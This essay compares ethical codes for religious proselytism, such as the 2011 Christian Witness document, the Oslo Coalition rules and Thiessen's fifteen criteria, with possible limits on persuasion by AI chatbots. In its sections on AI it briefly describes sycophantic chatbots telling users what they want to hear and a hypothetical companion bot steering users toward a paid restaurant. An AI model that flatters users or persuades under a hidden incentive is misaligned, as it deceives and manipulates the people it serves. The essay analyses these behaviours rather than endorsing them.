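# What ethical codes for proselytism and evangelism can teach about limits on AI persuasion

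## What is proselytism, and why compare it with AI persuasion?

Proselytism is the attempt to win a person over to another religion or worldview. The best-known examples are Christian missions and the Islamic invitation to faith, but an atheist who tries to persuade a neighbour to leave the church is also proselytising. Human rights law protects the practice. *Codes of conduct for religious persuasion* (Richards, Svendsen and Bless, 2010) traces that protection to the rights of conscience and free expression, which it sets against the listener's right to hold opinions without interference. Most disputes over proselytism arise where these rights conflict. During the twentieth century, churches began to write rules for such cases, mainly to exclude pressure, bribery, deception and the exploitation of people in need. AI chatbots now talk with people about faith, politics and morals, and the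 rules on how they may persuade are much newer.

### A word that went bad

Several other terms are close in meaning to proselytism. In Christian usage, *witness* means sharing one's faith by word or conduct while leaving the listener free to refuse. *Evangelism* is narrower and means telling people the gospel, the Christian message. Baptists prefer that word, while Catholics use the broader term *evangelization*. *Summons to Witness to Christ in Today's World*, a 1988 report by the Baptist World Alliance and the Vatican Secretariat for Promoting Christian Unity, compares the two churches' terms. It describes evangelization as including preaching to people outside the church in one's own society, carrying the message into other cultures, and deepening the faith of believers. *Mission* can be wider still, covering everything a church does in God's service. *Da'wah*, Arabic for a call or invitation,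 is the Islamic counterpart. Muslims use it for inviting outsiders to the faith and also for calling lapsed Muslims back.

*Conversion* is the intended result of all these activities. The *Doctrinal Note on Some Aspects of Evangelization* (2007), from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, defines it as a change in thinking and in acting, and distinguishes this from the looser sense of bringing a pagan into the Church. By the stricter definition, a person who signs a baptismal register in return for rice has not converted.

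"Proselytism" was originally a neutral word. In the Bible, a proselyte was a gentile who joined the Jewish community by believing in its God and accepting its law. Christians borrowed the word for converts from paganism, and until recent times, as the Baptist World Alliance and Vatican Secretariat for Promoting Christian Unity noted, they treated mission work and proselytism as equivalent. The word then took on two negative meanings. Some people came to use it for bad methods of seeking converts, and others for recruiting people who already belong to another church, or "sheep-stealing".

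The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of Protestant and Orthodox churches founded in 1948, has defined proselytism in two ways. A 1977 Council conference paper on relations with Jews repeated a definition that covers violating anyone's freedom from external coercion in religious matters, whether or not they are Christian. In 1997 the Council defined proselytism as encouraging Christians to change denomination by means that go against love and freedom.

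Thiessen and Schirrmacher (2018), in *An Evangelical View of Proselytism*, criticize the later definition for combining two questions: whether the method was wrong, and whether it was wrong to approach this person at all. They also object that it makes proselytism unethical by definition, so critics never have to defend their objection to a particular practice. They think it is unfair to evangelicals, who condemn the bad methods too. Their most serious charge is that some people who dislike evangelism altogether can dishonestly present that dislike as a complaint about methods. Thiessen and Schirrmacher have a stake in this, since evangelicals are, by their own account, the group that others most often accuse. They still seem right to separate objections to the method from other objections, and the distinction applies to AI too. Someone who calls a chatbot's answer manipulative may object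 to how it argued, or only to its conclusion.

The neutral sense is therefore more useful. In this sense, proselytism is any attempt to win a person over, and *improper proselytism* is an attempt that uses means the codes or courts condemn, such as coercion, inducement, deception or exploiting need.

### Why churches began to write rules

One reason was colonial history. In many countries missionaries had arrived alongside a foreign power, and the people they preached to could not easily separate the religious invitation from foreign rule. An international church conference at Oxford in 1937 declared that Christians must not exploit their nation's power to secure unjust privileges in another country. The theologian Vischer (1966), in *Religious Freedom*, remarked that this was far from obvious at the time. As the World Council of Churches prepared to meet in New Delhi in 1961, Christianity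 Today's *Missions at Delhi* expected Hindus, whose religion was resurgent, to ask whether Christian mission was "alien proselytism or even subversive colonialism".

Aid raised a second difficulty, because missions also ran schools, hospitals and relief work. A hungry person who receives a meal and a sermon from the same people may not feel free to decline the sermon. Churches also competed with each other for members. The Baptist and Catholic delegates of 1988 confessed that competition and bitterness among missionaries had put people off the gospel, and that both their churches had been guilty of proselytism in the bad sense.

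Violence was another motive for writing codes. Richards and colleagues cite a survey by the Pew Forum, an American research group, which found in 2009 that tensions between religious groups had involved physical violence in 126 of 198 countries. That figure covers religious hostility of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the violence conversion caused. The origin of the most widely backed modern code, *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World*, is better evidence of the motive. The Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue, a Vatican body, wrote it with the World Council of Churches and the World Evangelical Alliance and finished it in 2011. The three bodies began the work in response to interreligious tension and loss of life, and they acknowledged that Christians had sometimes taken part in the violence as well as suffered it.

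### The codes before 2000

The first principle came from the 1937 Oxford conference, where delegates accepted that churches could hardly claim freedom to preach and organise from the state while refusing it to others. They also warned their own churches against being complicit in the repression of rival ones. The World Council of Churches restated the case for religious freedom at its founding assembly in 1948. In 1956 it produced a report that distinguished witness from improper proselytism, and its New Delhi assembly accepted a report on the same subject in 1961.

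Vischer used this work to argue for having codes. He argued that a state can protect religious freedom as a civil right, but that only the crudest forms of proselytism violate that right. The subtler forms disappear only when churches accept responsibility for one another. This claim about the limits of law is convenient for anyone who would rather govern themselves, so it needs testing against what voluntary rules have achieved.

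The Catholic Church took its main step on 7 December 1965, when the Second Vatican Council, a gathering of the world's Catholic bishops, issued *Dignitatis Humanae*. This declaration committed the bishops to religious freedom as a right of every person. They held that religious communities may teach and bear witness in public without hindrance, but that everyone must avoid any hint of coercion and any persuasion that is "dishonorable or unworthy, especially when dealing with poor or uneducated people". They described such conduct as an abuse of the persuader's right and a violation of the listener's.

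In that text, the bishops required "psychological freedom" as well as immunity from external coercion, so avoiding force is not enough. They also singled out certain listeners because of their circumstances, so the same words might be acceptable with one audience and wrong with another.

In 1974, evangelicals admitted in the Lausanne Covenant, a statement of their belief and purpose, that in their eagerness for a response they had manipulated their hearers "through pressure techniques". In the same passage, quoted in Christian Today's *Setting a biblical standard in Christian witness*, they regretted being unduly preoccupied with statistics and even using them dishonestly.

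By 1988 the Baptist and Catholic delegates had agreed on a list of things to avoid. It included physical violence, moral compulsion, offers of material advantage, the misuse of distress or lack of education, and unfair comparisons of one church's ideals with another's failings. It also included psychological pressure, for which they gave the example of certain advertising techniques in the mass media. So the drafters recognized, before the web existed, that improper pressure could be applied without a missionary present.

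The next year communist governments began to fall across Eastern Europe, and missionaries hurried into countries that had been largely closed to them. Orthodox churches regarded much of this territory as their own. The Christian Century reported in 2006 that the Russian Orthodox Church was still accusing Rome of encroachment, while in Latin America evangelical and Pentecostal missionaries were challenging the traditional Catholic churches. Catholics therefore had a fair reason to want rules that bind both sides, since they were accused of encroachment in one region and had their own complaint about it in the other. Catholics and Pentecostals held a dialogue from 1990 to 1997 that ended in the Pontifical Council for Promoting Christian Unity's *Evangelization, Proselytism and Common Witness*.

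The history of these codes is largely Christian because they grew out of arguments among churches, though Muslims have their own long tradition of thought about da'wah. When the Vatican and the World Council of Churches launched their joint project in 2006, the Council's Hans Ucko hoped it would start a similar discussion among Muslims, according to the Pluralism Project's *World Council of Churches Proposes Code of Conduct for Religious Conversion* (2006).

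### How an AI system comes to persuade

A *language model* is a computer program that learns to produce language by processing a vast amount of text. A *chatbot* is a product that lets people converse with such a model. The *developer* trains the model, and the *operator* builds a product on it and sets its instructions. One company may do both, or they may be separate companies with no direct contact. An operator usually gives its instructions in a *system prompt*, which the model receives before the conversation starts and the user normally does not see. An operator can use a one-paragraph system prompt to turn a general-purpose model into a Bible tutor, a sales assistant or a companion.

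A chatbot's answers also depend on the user. *Personalisation* means fitting a reply to what the system has stored or inferred about the person. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot might praise one user's courage in leaving a church and another's loyalty in staying. Both might feel surer of their choice without having learned much.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. The definition leaves out intention, so it includes persuasion that nobody meant to happen. The paper's leading example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 was checking a conversational model called LaMDA for discriminatory language and came to believe that it was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of that.

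At the other end, the paper gives the hypothetical example of a virtual romantic partner that answers a question about dinner by naming a restaurant that has paid for the mention. This would be a *hidden incentive*, an undisclosed aim built into the system that serves someone other than the user. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft first developed in Asia, falls somewhere between. Its designers optimised it for the number of exchanges in a session, which by their own figures reached 23, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Long conversations build familiarity that a later persuader could use, even if they don't themselves push anyone towards a creed.

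### What the comparison is good for

People now ask chatbots some of the questions they once asked clergy. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) mentions a chatbot Jesus that hears confessions. Asia Times (2026) reports that growing numbers of people seem to seek spiritual guidance this way, though no official statistics exist. In two studies with 695 Americans, Zheng and Law's *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026) tested whether believers avoid AI for moral guidance and found that they were instead inclined to seek it.

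The parties are unequal in both settings, but in different ways. A missionary may control access to schooling or food. A chatbot's advantage is more likely to come from its records about the user and its operator's ability to run millions of conversations at once, each with its own pitch.

The most instructive similarity, though, is that the persuader may be sincere. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith holds that people who do not know Christ lack "a tremendous benefit", and that living without the truth about ultimate questions is an evil. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to pressure others, yet in the same document the Congregation forbids coercion and improper enticement. Laws against fraud are a poorer model because they deal mainly with people who know they are cheating. Mission codes restrain people who think they are offering others a great good. AI developers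 who want their models to correct falsehoods or improve lives are more like these missionaries than like swindlers. The Lausanne confession is a warning to them, because zeal for a good outcome led evangelicals to use pressure techniques.

The codes also work without agreement about who is right. Baptists and Catholics agreed on which methods to avoid even though they remained divided over infant baptism and devotion to Mary. That is encouraging for AI, because no developer could get its users to agree on religion or politics. The codes still allow people to argue for their beliefs, and the Congregation explicitly rejects the view that any attempt to convince another person limits that person's freedom. A rule that banned chatbots from ever arguing for a conclusion would be stricter than any the churches imposed on themselves.

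One weakness of the comparison is that the reasons behind the religious rules may not all apply to AI. The Second Vatican Council held that faith is by its nature a free act, so forcing a conversion cannot produce faith. Much of what a chatbot might argue for doesn't depend on free choice in this way. If a chatbot frightens a man into seeing a doctor about a real tumour, he still benefits. Objecting to that requires the Council's other argument, that improper persuasion wrongs the listener whatever it achieves. How much of the religious codes applies to AI depends a good deal on whether this second argument holds without the first.

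Little writing appears to compare missionary ethics with AI persuasion. A personal blog post, The Quantum Spiritualist's *AI Chatbots Could Proselytize Better Than Religious Missionaries* (2025), makes the comparison, but enthusiastically, as a forecast of better outreach. ST Network's *What the Christian mission gains and loses in the age of AI* instead discusses how the technology affects missions. The closest research is *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), which presented twenty language models with hypothetical changes of religion and scored how much each reply encouraged the change. It tested whether a model treats a move from one faith to another the same way as the move back, so a chatbot that pressed every user equally hard could still pass.

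## What do the religious codes of conduct require?

Religious codes of conduct are short, voluntary documents, and their drafters usually mean them as a starting point. The Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and its two partners recommended the twelve principles of *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World* (2011) and asked churches to base their own guidelines on them. The most detailed code is *Missionary activities and human rights* (2009), from the Oslo Coalition, an international network of religious and humanist groups, researchers and campaigners. The Coalition also hoped that each mission would write its own rules. Members of the Islamic Council of Norway and the Norwegian Humanist Association advised the drafters.

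Two other codes are shorter. A meeting of experts in Spain adopted the International Religious Liberty Association's *Guiding Principles for the Responsible Dissemination of Religion or Belief* (2000) by consensus. The Christian Muslim Forum, a national body of Christians and Muslims, issued the ten-point *Ethical Guidelines for Christian and Muslim Witness in Britain* (2009). Richards and colleagues date these guidelines to 2006 in a footnote and to 2009 in their appendix. The later date is right. *Ethical Evangelism* (2009), a blog post of 23 June, announced the launch for the following day, and the Forum's *Review of the Year 2009* also places it in June. The Forum dates from 2006, which may explain the error.

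Richards and colleagues compared nineteen codes. Christians wrote twelve of them for their own use, interfaith groups wrote five, and non-governmental organisations wrote two. The set includes no code that Muslims, Jews, Hindus or Buddhists wrote solely for themselves. Their views appear mostly in joint statements and testimony, especially from a meeting in Lariano, Italy, in May 2006, which began the work that led to the 2011 document.

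Twenty-seven people from Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam, Judaism and the Yoruba religion of West Africa met to discuss conversion. In their report, published by the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and World Council of Churches (2006), they admitted that they could not agree even on what "conversion" means. They did agree that everyone may invite others to understand their faith, that aid should have no ulterior motive, and that no religious organisation should take advantage of children or disabled people. They also wrote that all should "heal themselves from the obsession of converting others".

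The Christian drafters quoted this passage in the appendix to their 2011 document but cut the remark about obsession from the middle of it. Hans Ucko, who ran the World Council's interreligious programme, had already told Christian colleagues in 2007 that the Lariano text was "not a received or adopted document", according to the World Council of Churches' *Current Dialogue* (2008). The omission is understandable, since bodies that regard mission as essential to the church could hardly call it an obsession. But some participants at Lariano objected to the aim of converting others as well as to the methods, and the code that followed deals only with methods.

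### Aid, schooling and healing

In the fourth principle of the 2011 document, the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and its partners describe serving people in need through schools, health care and relief work as an integral part of witness. They also tell Christians to refrain from "all forms of allurements, including financial incentives and rewards", when they serve others. They don't explain how to tell an allurement from an ordinary act of service. The care at a mission hospital might be both, depending on what patients believe they owe in return.

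Under the fifth principle, Christians may practise ministries of healing, such as prayer for the sick, but should make sure that they do not exploit people's vulnerability and need for healing. This is a separate problem from bribery. A sick person may accept a claim because it offers hope, even if nobody has attached a condition to the offer.

The Oslo Coalition went into much more practical detail. Under its rules, charity is an end in itself, and an organisation that provides it should be open about its religious affiliation and mission. The organisation may not combine aid with preaching in ways that impair people's freedom to choose whether to listen. It also may not expect anything in return, explicitly or implicitly, such as attending a service or expressing agreement.

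The Coalition also recognised that destitute people often find it hard to assert their own religious identity, and it asked staff to assure themselves that any acceptance is genuine. A missionary who follows this rule has to question the agreement they were hoping for. Few persuaders work that way, and a company that measures its chatbot by how often users agree would be doing the opposite.

The Oslo rules on schools allow religious bodies to promote their own tradition, but not to offer education merely to gain a foothold in another community. Staff need parents' explicit and voluntary consent before involving a child of another faith in religious activities. They should also leave the child free to practise the family's religion at school.

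The International Religious Liberty Association condemned the use of material incentives to exploit poor people so that they will "keep or change" their religion. A church that gives food to its poorest members on condition that they stay would therefore break the rule, as would a rival that gives them food to leave. Most arguments about inducement concern newcomers, so it is easy to forget existing members.

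### Pressure and fair argument

All four codes rule out coercion, including coercion that isn't physical. In their sixth principle, the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and its partners reject violence, "even psychological or social, including the abuse of power". The International Religious Liberty Association also rules out psychological coercion, and adds that persuaders should not force anyone to break natural ties with family. Neither group defines psychological coercion, which is the hardest part of the question.

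David Elcott, a Jewish participant at Lariano, illustrated social pressure with the example of the composer Gustav Mahler, who converted to become a conductor in Vienna. In his testimony, published by the World Council of Churches, Elcott pointed out that nobody "forces" a person in this position to join the majority. The pressure comes from the opportunities that remain closed to people who don't join.

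The codes also restrict what a persuader may tell people about rival beliefs. The tenth principle of the 2011 document bans false witness, so Christians must not misrepresent other religions. The document also encourages them to acknowledge what is true and good in those religions. The International Religious Liberty Association set a more exact standard, under which a speaker should compare the ideals of one community with the ideals of another, "and not with the alleged failures of others". A preacher who compares the Sermon on the Mount with a list of crimes by Muslims breaks this rule even if every item on the list is accurate.

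There is less agreement on how much criticism is acceptable. Under the Christian Muslim Forum's guidelines, believers should speak clearly about their faith even when that is uncomfortable or controversial, but without demeaning or ridiculing other faiths. The Oslo Coalition held that nobody can prohibit criticism of religion, but that missionaries should limit themselves to well-reasoned critique and rational comparison, without hostility or ridicule. Some missionaries find even such rules too strict. In a November 2009 debate on Premier Unbelievable (2009) about whether the Forum's guidelines stifle free speech, Jay Smith, an evangelist to Muslims with a "no-holds-barred" approach, disagreed with parts of them.

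### Open aims and the undercover exception

A persuader can describe every religion accurately and still conceal the purpose of the conversation. The Christian Muslim Forum's eighth guideline requires believers to be honest about their motives and to tell people in advance when an event will include the sharing of faith. The Oslo Coalition asked schools and charities for similar openness, and told missionaries not to seek acceptance by adopting the outward appearance of another religion.

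Elcott gave the Lariano meeting an example of this. A messianic Protestant group had opened what looked like a synagogue in Philadelphia, with a rabbi, prayer shawls and a Torah, to draw Jews towards Christianity. In the account that the World Council of Churches printed, Elcott objected to the disguise but defended the right to proclaim a faith openly and welcomed competition between religions.

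The Oslo Coalition nevertheless made an exception. It does not recommend undercover missionary work and wants missionaries to respect the country's laws, but it held that such work "could be considered" where the authorities or others seriously violate the target group's freedom of religion. There is a fair argument for this, because in a state that jails missionaries, a rule of full disclosure would leave people with only the official view.

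The exception covers two different deceptions, which the Coalition did not separate. A missionary who enters a country as an English teacher but tells an interested friend the truth deceives only the government. One who also hides the purpose of the friendship deceives the friend, whom the rules are supposed to protect. The argument about repression supports only deceiving the government.

### Reflection time

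In the eleventh principle of the 2011 document, the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and its partners call a change of religion a decisive step that requires "sufficient time for adequate reflection and preparation" and full personal freedom. They set no minimum period and name no one to check compliance. The Oslo Coalition has a narrower rule that organisations helping people in vulnerable situations should give them time to consider any new religious choice carefully. The other two codes have no rule on reflection time.

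Jewish practice gives the idea much more substance. Alice Shalvi, an Israeli educator, described it in testimony published by the World Council of Churches. The rabbis of the Talmud at first tried to dissuade would-be converts, warning them that the people of Israel were "wretched, driven about, exiled, and in constant suffering". Only those who understood this and still wished to join went on to learn the commandments. Many rabbis today ask a candidate to wait at least a year before making a final decision. The candidate then studies, possibly for several years, and takes an oral examination before three rabbis.

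The rabbis' practice goes further than the Christian rule, because they put the case against joining before they would teach anything else, while missionaries who follow the 2011 document need only avoid hurrying people. The difference is rooted in theology. Traditional Judaism gives its followers less reason to hurry because, as Elcott explained, a righteous gentile has a place in the world to come without converting. A missionary who believes that an unconverted neighbour may be lost has far more reason to fear a year's delay. The 2011 document deserves credit for accepting the principle anyway, though that fear may also explain why it sets no minimum period.

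### What the listener's side owes

Most codes address only the persuader. The Oslo Coalition also wrote rules for the people and communities that missionaries approach. Those approached should recognise that others have a right to teach their own religion, and that each member of the community being approached has a right to adopt a new one. Under these rules, a woman's choice does not depend on what her husband or family decides.

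The Coalition also set out a procedure for complaints. Members of a community who think a missionary has acted unethically should first speak to that person, then to the leaders of the missionary's organisation. The Coalition recommended that interreligious councils mediate, and reserved legal action for cases where dialogue fails to protect people's rights.

The last of the Christian Muslim Forum guidelines requires believers to respect a loved one's decision to leave the faith, and not to force them to stay or harass them afterwards. In a page of answers about the Forum's *Ethical Guidelines*, its director, Julian Bond, said members knew of converts in both directions who had been mistreated in England. A questioner cited a 2007 poll in which 36 percent of young Muslims in Britain said that Muslims who convert to Christianity should die for it. Bond called the figure disturbing and acknowledged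 that some Christians were also unwilling to sign the guidelines. Shaykh Ibrahim Mogra of the Muslim Council of Britain supported the guidelines and, in Christian Today's *New guidelines to help Christians and Muslims share faith*, urged respect for anyone who converts from either faith.

The best-known Islamic text on the subject is verse 2:256 of the Qur'an, "there is no compulsion in religion". Muslims cite it against forced conversion. Whether it also protects a Muslim who wants to leave Islam is much more contentious. Rashied Omar, a South African imam, told the Lariano meeting that most classical and modern Muslim jurists treat leaving Islam as a crime deserving death, and that only a minority of scholars accept a right to leave. In the text the World Council of Churches published, he told fellow Muslims to stop hiding behind a 1976 Christian-Muslim statement that affirmed "the right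 to convince or to be convinced". The Forum answered that the saying of Muhammad which prescribes death for apostates belongs to Islam's early days, when leaving amounted to treason, and that the Qur'an contains no such penalty.

Omar also asked Christians for restraint. He recalled that in 2003, about a month after the invasion of Iraq, the American relief organisation Samaritan's Purse was waiting at the border to begin what it called "aid evangelism". He argued that while such work continues, Muslim hardliners will dismiss any reform of the apostasy laws as a trick to make conversion easier. Each side's restraint therefore depends partly on the other's. The United Evangelical Mission's *Declaration*, a Christian-Muslim statement of 2017, makes this a mutual promise: "Da'wa protects the right of mission, and mission protects the right of da'wa."

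### The rules side by side

| Rule | Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and partners, 2011 | Oslo Coalition, 2009 | International Religious Liberty Association, 2000 | Christian Muslim Forum, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coercion | No violence, including psychological and social | No coercion or manipulation | No physical or psychological coercion | Never coercive |
| No inducement | No allurements, financial or other | No religious obligations attached to charity | No material incentives to keep or change religion | No financial, material or other inducements |
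| No exploiting need | Covers poverty and the need for healing | Aid must leave people free not to listen | Aid must not exploit the poor and vulnerable | No manipulating need or personal crises |
| Care for vulnerable audiences | People who are poor or seeking healing | Children, women, refugees and asylum seekers | Poor and vulnerable people | Children, young people and vulnerable adults |
| Fairness to rival beliefs | No false witness; criticism with respect | Reasoned critique allowed; no ridicule | Compare ideals with ideals; no ridicule | No demeaning or ridicule |
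| Open aims | Condemns deception; no specific duty to disclose | Disclose affiliation and aims; undercover exception | General honesty only | Disclose motives, and say when an event includes faith-sharing |
| Reflection time | Sufficient time before any change of religion | Time for people in vulnerable situations | No rule | No rule |
| Respect for the answer | Full personal freedom to decide | Freedom to keep or change religion | Freedom to choose or reject | No resentment; no harassment of people who leave |

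All four groups of drafters condemned coercion, inducement and the exploitation of need. Only two wrote a specific duty to disclose one's aims, although the Lariano participants also asked for transparency, and only two asked for time for reflection. Anyone who bases limits on AI persuasion on the disclosure and reflection rules can't claim that religious bodies unanimously accept them, and will need to defend them on their merits.

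Richards and colleagues report a further rule from outside these four. The Danish and Norwegian mission councils require missionaries to safeguard people's personal information and addresses. This is mostly office routine for a mission, but it would matter far more for a chatbot that remembers what its users have confided.

### Where the codes and traditions disagree

Some of the disagreements are about technique. The World Council of Churches' 1997 code treats some house calls and media campaigns as coercive, while the Oslo Coalition permits door-to-door work that respects privacy and local norms. Two church codes call it a scandal to present one's own church as "the true church", but the Oslo Coalition considered claims to truth part of missionary activity.

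Richards and colleagues prefer the Oslo approach. They argue that codes written by established churches can work like a cartel's bylaws by making it harder for newcomers to compete. Svendsen, one of the three, sat on the Oslo Coalition's board, so he was hardly neutral. The argument is still a good one, because a rule against approaching members of another church favours churches that already have members.

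A deeper disagreement is over whether anyone should seek converts at all. In his testimony to the World Council of Churches and its partners at Lariano, the Hindu scholar Anantanand Rambachan rejected the idea that Hindus have no wish to persuade. He pointed to the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, which promises the highest reward to those who share its teaching with Krishna's devotees. He thought Hindus were disturbed by the suspicion that a plan to convert the whole world lies behind everything Christians do. A rule about financial incentives will not reassure someone who suspects this, because even unconditional kindness looks like part of the plan.

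Rambachan was just as critical of his fellow Hindus. He observed that the largest numbers of Hindu converts to Buddhism and Christianity come from the so-called untouchable castes. Hindus who blame these conversions on bribery or trickery, he argued, treat the converts as children and avoid asking what they wanted to escape. Anyone using a theory of manipulation can make the same mistake, because it is tempting to conclude that people who reach the wrong answer must have been manipulated.

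The Hindu American Foundation takes a harder line. It wants to amend Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to add a freedom to "retain" one's religion, and it asks states to prosecute conversion by force, fraud or conditional aid. The Foundation relies on Kuppa's contrast, in *Predatory Proselytism*, between such conversions and ethical ones, which come from genuine faith, belief, study or religious experience. The UN Human Rights Committee already reads existing law as protecting the right to keep one's religion, as Richards and colleagues note, so adding "retain" might change little by itself. But the Foundation also wants freedom from religious "intrusion", which could restrict honest persuasion as well. Alongside these demands, it calls for pluralist and non-pluralist religions to write ethical guidelines together.

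Buddhist views are harder to find in this material. Hinduism Today lists participants from Taiwan and Japan at Lariano, including a Buddhist nun, but none of the five testimonies the World Council published is from a Buddhist. In 2004, a consultation of Theravada Buddhist and Christian leaders concluded that some conversions are genuine and spiritual while others are not, and expressed concern about growing tension in Theravada countries. The Hindu American Foundation quotes a stronger remark from 1999, in which the Dalai Lama called the idea of propagating religion "outdated".

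Christians disagree about whether some groups should be exempt from evangelism. After the Holocaust, the Catholic theologian Gregory Baum, himself a convert from Judaism, wrote that asking Jews to become Christians was a spiritual way of "blotting them out of existence". But in a 1989 statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ecumenical Debate*, fifteen evangelical theologians argued that failing to preach to Jews would itself be a form of anti-Semitism, because it would deprive them of the right to hear the gospel.

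Wande Abimbola, who represented the Yoruba religion, made the most radical objection at Lariano. In testimony that the World Council of Churches published, he called conversion a form of genocide, because peoples who give up their religion often lose their language and way of life too. He blamed much of this on conquest and "subtle brainwashing." His claim that conversion does no good to anybody is too sweeping, because it ignores the people in Rambachan's account who had good reason to leave. But the loss he described can happen without bad methods. If ten thousand families each changed religion freely, after a year's thought and with no inducement, their language could still disappear even if nobody broke a rule.

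## What separates acceptable persuasion from manipulation?

All four main codes rule out non-physical coercion, but their drafters did not explain how to recognise it. The Canadian philosopher Elmer Thiessen tried to do so in *The Ethics of Evangelism* (2011), which he wrote for sceptics who think proselytism is always wrong and for believers who think any method of saving souls is acceptable. Thiessen is himself an evangelical, and he describes the book as "an exercise of advocacy, not of disinterested neutrality" (quoted by the Lutheran pastor Richard Dowhower in *Book Review*, 2012).

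### The defence of proselytism

Thiessen defines proselytism as a deliberate attempt to convert people through communication, where conversion means a change of belief, behaviour, identity and belonging. He bases his ethics on the dignity of persons, drawing on Immanuel Kant's view that people are ends in themselves and never merely means, and adds a duty of care.

Some critics of proselytism point to consequences such as resentment, division and holy wars. Thiessen admits some truth in this, but he thinks they overgeneralise and leave out benefits such as the relief from guilt that many converts have found. Others object in principle, because they consider persuasion itself immoral or religious claims too uncertain to press on anyone. Thiessen answers that people spend much of their lives trying to persuade each other, about religion as about other things. He argues that sharing one's convictions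 is part of one's own dignity, and that trying to correct another person's error honours them, while indifference insults them. Shenk (2012), reviewing *The Ethics of Evangelism*, makes the fair point that critics of proselytism are inconsistent, because they say little against advertising, which is just as relentless.

This is a good defence of persuasion between people, but only part of it applies to a chatbot. A missionary who has to keep quiet about God loses something that matters to her. A chatbot probably loses nothing when its developer stops it from arguing for a tax policy, so the case for letting it argue has to rest on what listeners gain.

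Reimer (2012), in another review of *The Ethics of Evangelism*, thinks Thiessen conflates persuasion with proselytism. She points out that coaxing a child to try a new food is very different from trying to change someone's deepest commitments. She also draws on the Jewish philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that an ethical relationship protects the other person's freedom to be different. An evangelist wants to make the other person less different, so Reimer finds something narcissistic in the goal itself, even when the method is gentle.

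Reimer's appeal to Levinas would rule out too much persuasion. Wakefield (2014), in *Doing Evangelism Ethically*, gives the example of a doctor whose patient smokes heavily and doesn't believe it does any harm. Respect for the patient seems to require the doctor to try to change the patient's mind. Reimer's point about the size of the change is stronger. A convert may lose a family, whereas losing an argument about dinner has almost no consequences, so a trick that is harmless in a small matter could be unacceptable in a large one.

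### The fifteen criteria

Thiessen's first two criteria ask missionaries to respect people's dignity and to care for the whole person. Four more deal with coercion, whether physical, psychological, social or through inducement. Rationality, truthfulness and humility govern how missionaries present their claims to truth. The rationality criterion is surprisingly mild, since it condemns only attempts to sidestep human reason entirely. The remaining six criteria are tolerance, motivation, results, identity, cultural sensitivity and the golden rule. Under "results", missionaries should not be preoccupied with success and church growth. The golden rule requires them to grant other religions the same right to proselytise.

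The four criteria on coercion address the most common complaints. The ban on physical coercion covers force and threats of force. Thiessen acknowledges that a threat does not strictly remove the choice, since many people in history refused to convert at swordpoint, but he keeps the rule because most people cannot hold out.

Under the psychological criterion, missionaries must avoid "excessive" manipulation, so applying it depends largely on what counts as excessive. Thiessen examines several attempts to make the word more exact. Edgar Schein, who studied American prisoners of the Chinese Communists, described persuasion that was unusually intense and prolonged and that the prisoners could not escape. Thiessen asks how intense and how prolonged it has to be. Richard Ofshe looked for coercion in attacks on a person's sense of self, but Thiessen replies that any serious change of belief will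 unsettle it. Margaret Singer and Marsha Addis pointed to groups that control recruits' surroundings and cut them off from old friends. Thiessen answers that state schools also put people in a contrived environment.

The comparison with schools is weak, because pupils go home to parents who may disagree with the teacher. Thiessen has better evidence in Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church, often called the Moonies. She found that a third of the people who joined had left of their own accord after four months, and that few stayed longer than two years. Recruits could clearly still make choices. But we can learn little from these departures about the people who stayed, or about how freely any of the recruits had joined.

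The social criterion forbids missionaries to exploit unequal power. Wakefield mentions employers who hired only people who attended the right church or chapel, a practice that involves neither threats nor argument. The inducement criterion forbids using money, gifts or privileges to entice people to convert, which Wakefield calls the carrot to coercion's stick. When missionaries combine aid with preaching, Thiessen asks them to be more careful the greater the need. He sees nothing coercive in the Mennonite relief agency that prints "In the name of Christ" on its sacks of grain and says no more about it.

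### Vague rules and clear cases

Thiessen admits that the criteria on psychological coercion, social coercion and inducement are vague, and he thinks some vagueness is unavoidable. In 2018, he and Schirrmacher again conceded that it is hard to say when criticism of another church becomes unfair, or what it means to exploit someone's loneliness, but they still held that the principles stand. Vagueness is one of Thiessen's reasons for not wanting to turn the criteria into law, although courts have had to decide what counts as "improper" proselytism.

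His remedy is a continuum with two clear ends. He puts "flirty fishing" at the bad end. In this 1970s practice, women in a sect called the Children of God began sexual relationships with men to recruit them, and the sect's leader reported in 1979 that they had won nearly 19,000 people. His example for the good end is a Jehovah's Witness who stands quietly on a street corner in Denver, holding out a magazine to anyone who wants it. He recommends judging anything in between case by case, following Aristotle's advice to seek only as much precision as the subject allows.

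Thiessen thinks earlier scholars started their scales in the wrong place. The philosopher Margaret Battin ranked ways of seeking converts by how aggressive they are, and treated the more aggressive ones as more objectionable. As Thiessen reads her, even the mildest method on the scale is a little aggressive and so a little wrong. A critic who uses such a scale has assumed, without proving it, that seeking converts is always at least a little wrong. Thiessen insists that one end of the scale must be persuasion with nothing wrong with it.

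Wakefield describes a case that falls somewhere between acceptable persuasion and manipulation. When he was a young man, two men outside Sheffield market asked him whether he was happy with his life. They turned out to be from the Unification Church, and he later went to their house with his wife and a Christian friend. The hosts were friendly and served a meal. When the friend began telling other guests about Jesus, the hosts made all three of them leave. Wakefield felt that the men had picked him out as vulnerable, and he also wonders whether it was fair of his own party to evangelise somebody else's guests. The criteria help identify the relevant details, such as the meal, the choice of target and the refusal to let guests hear a rival view, but they don't settle whether anyone acted unacceptably.

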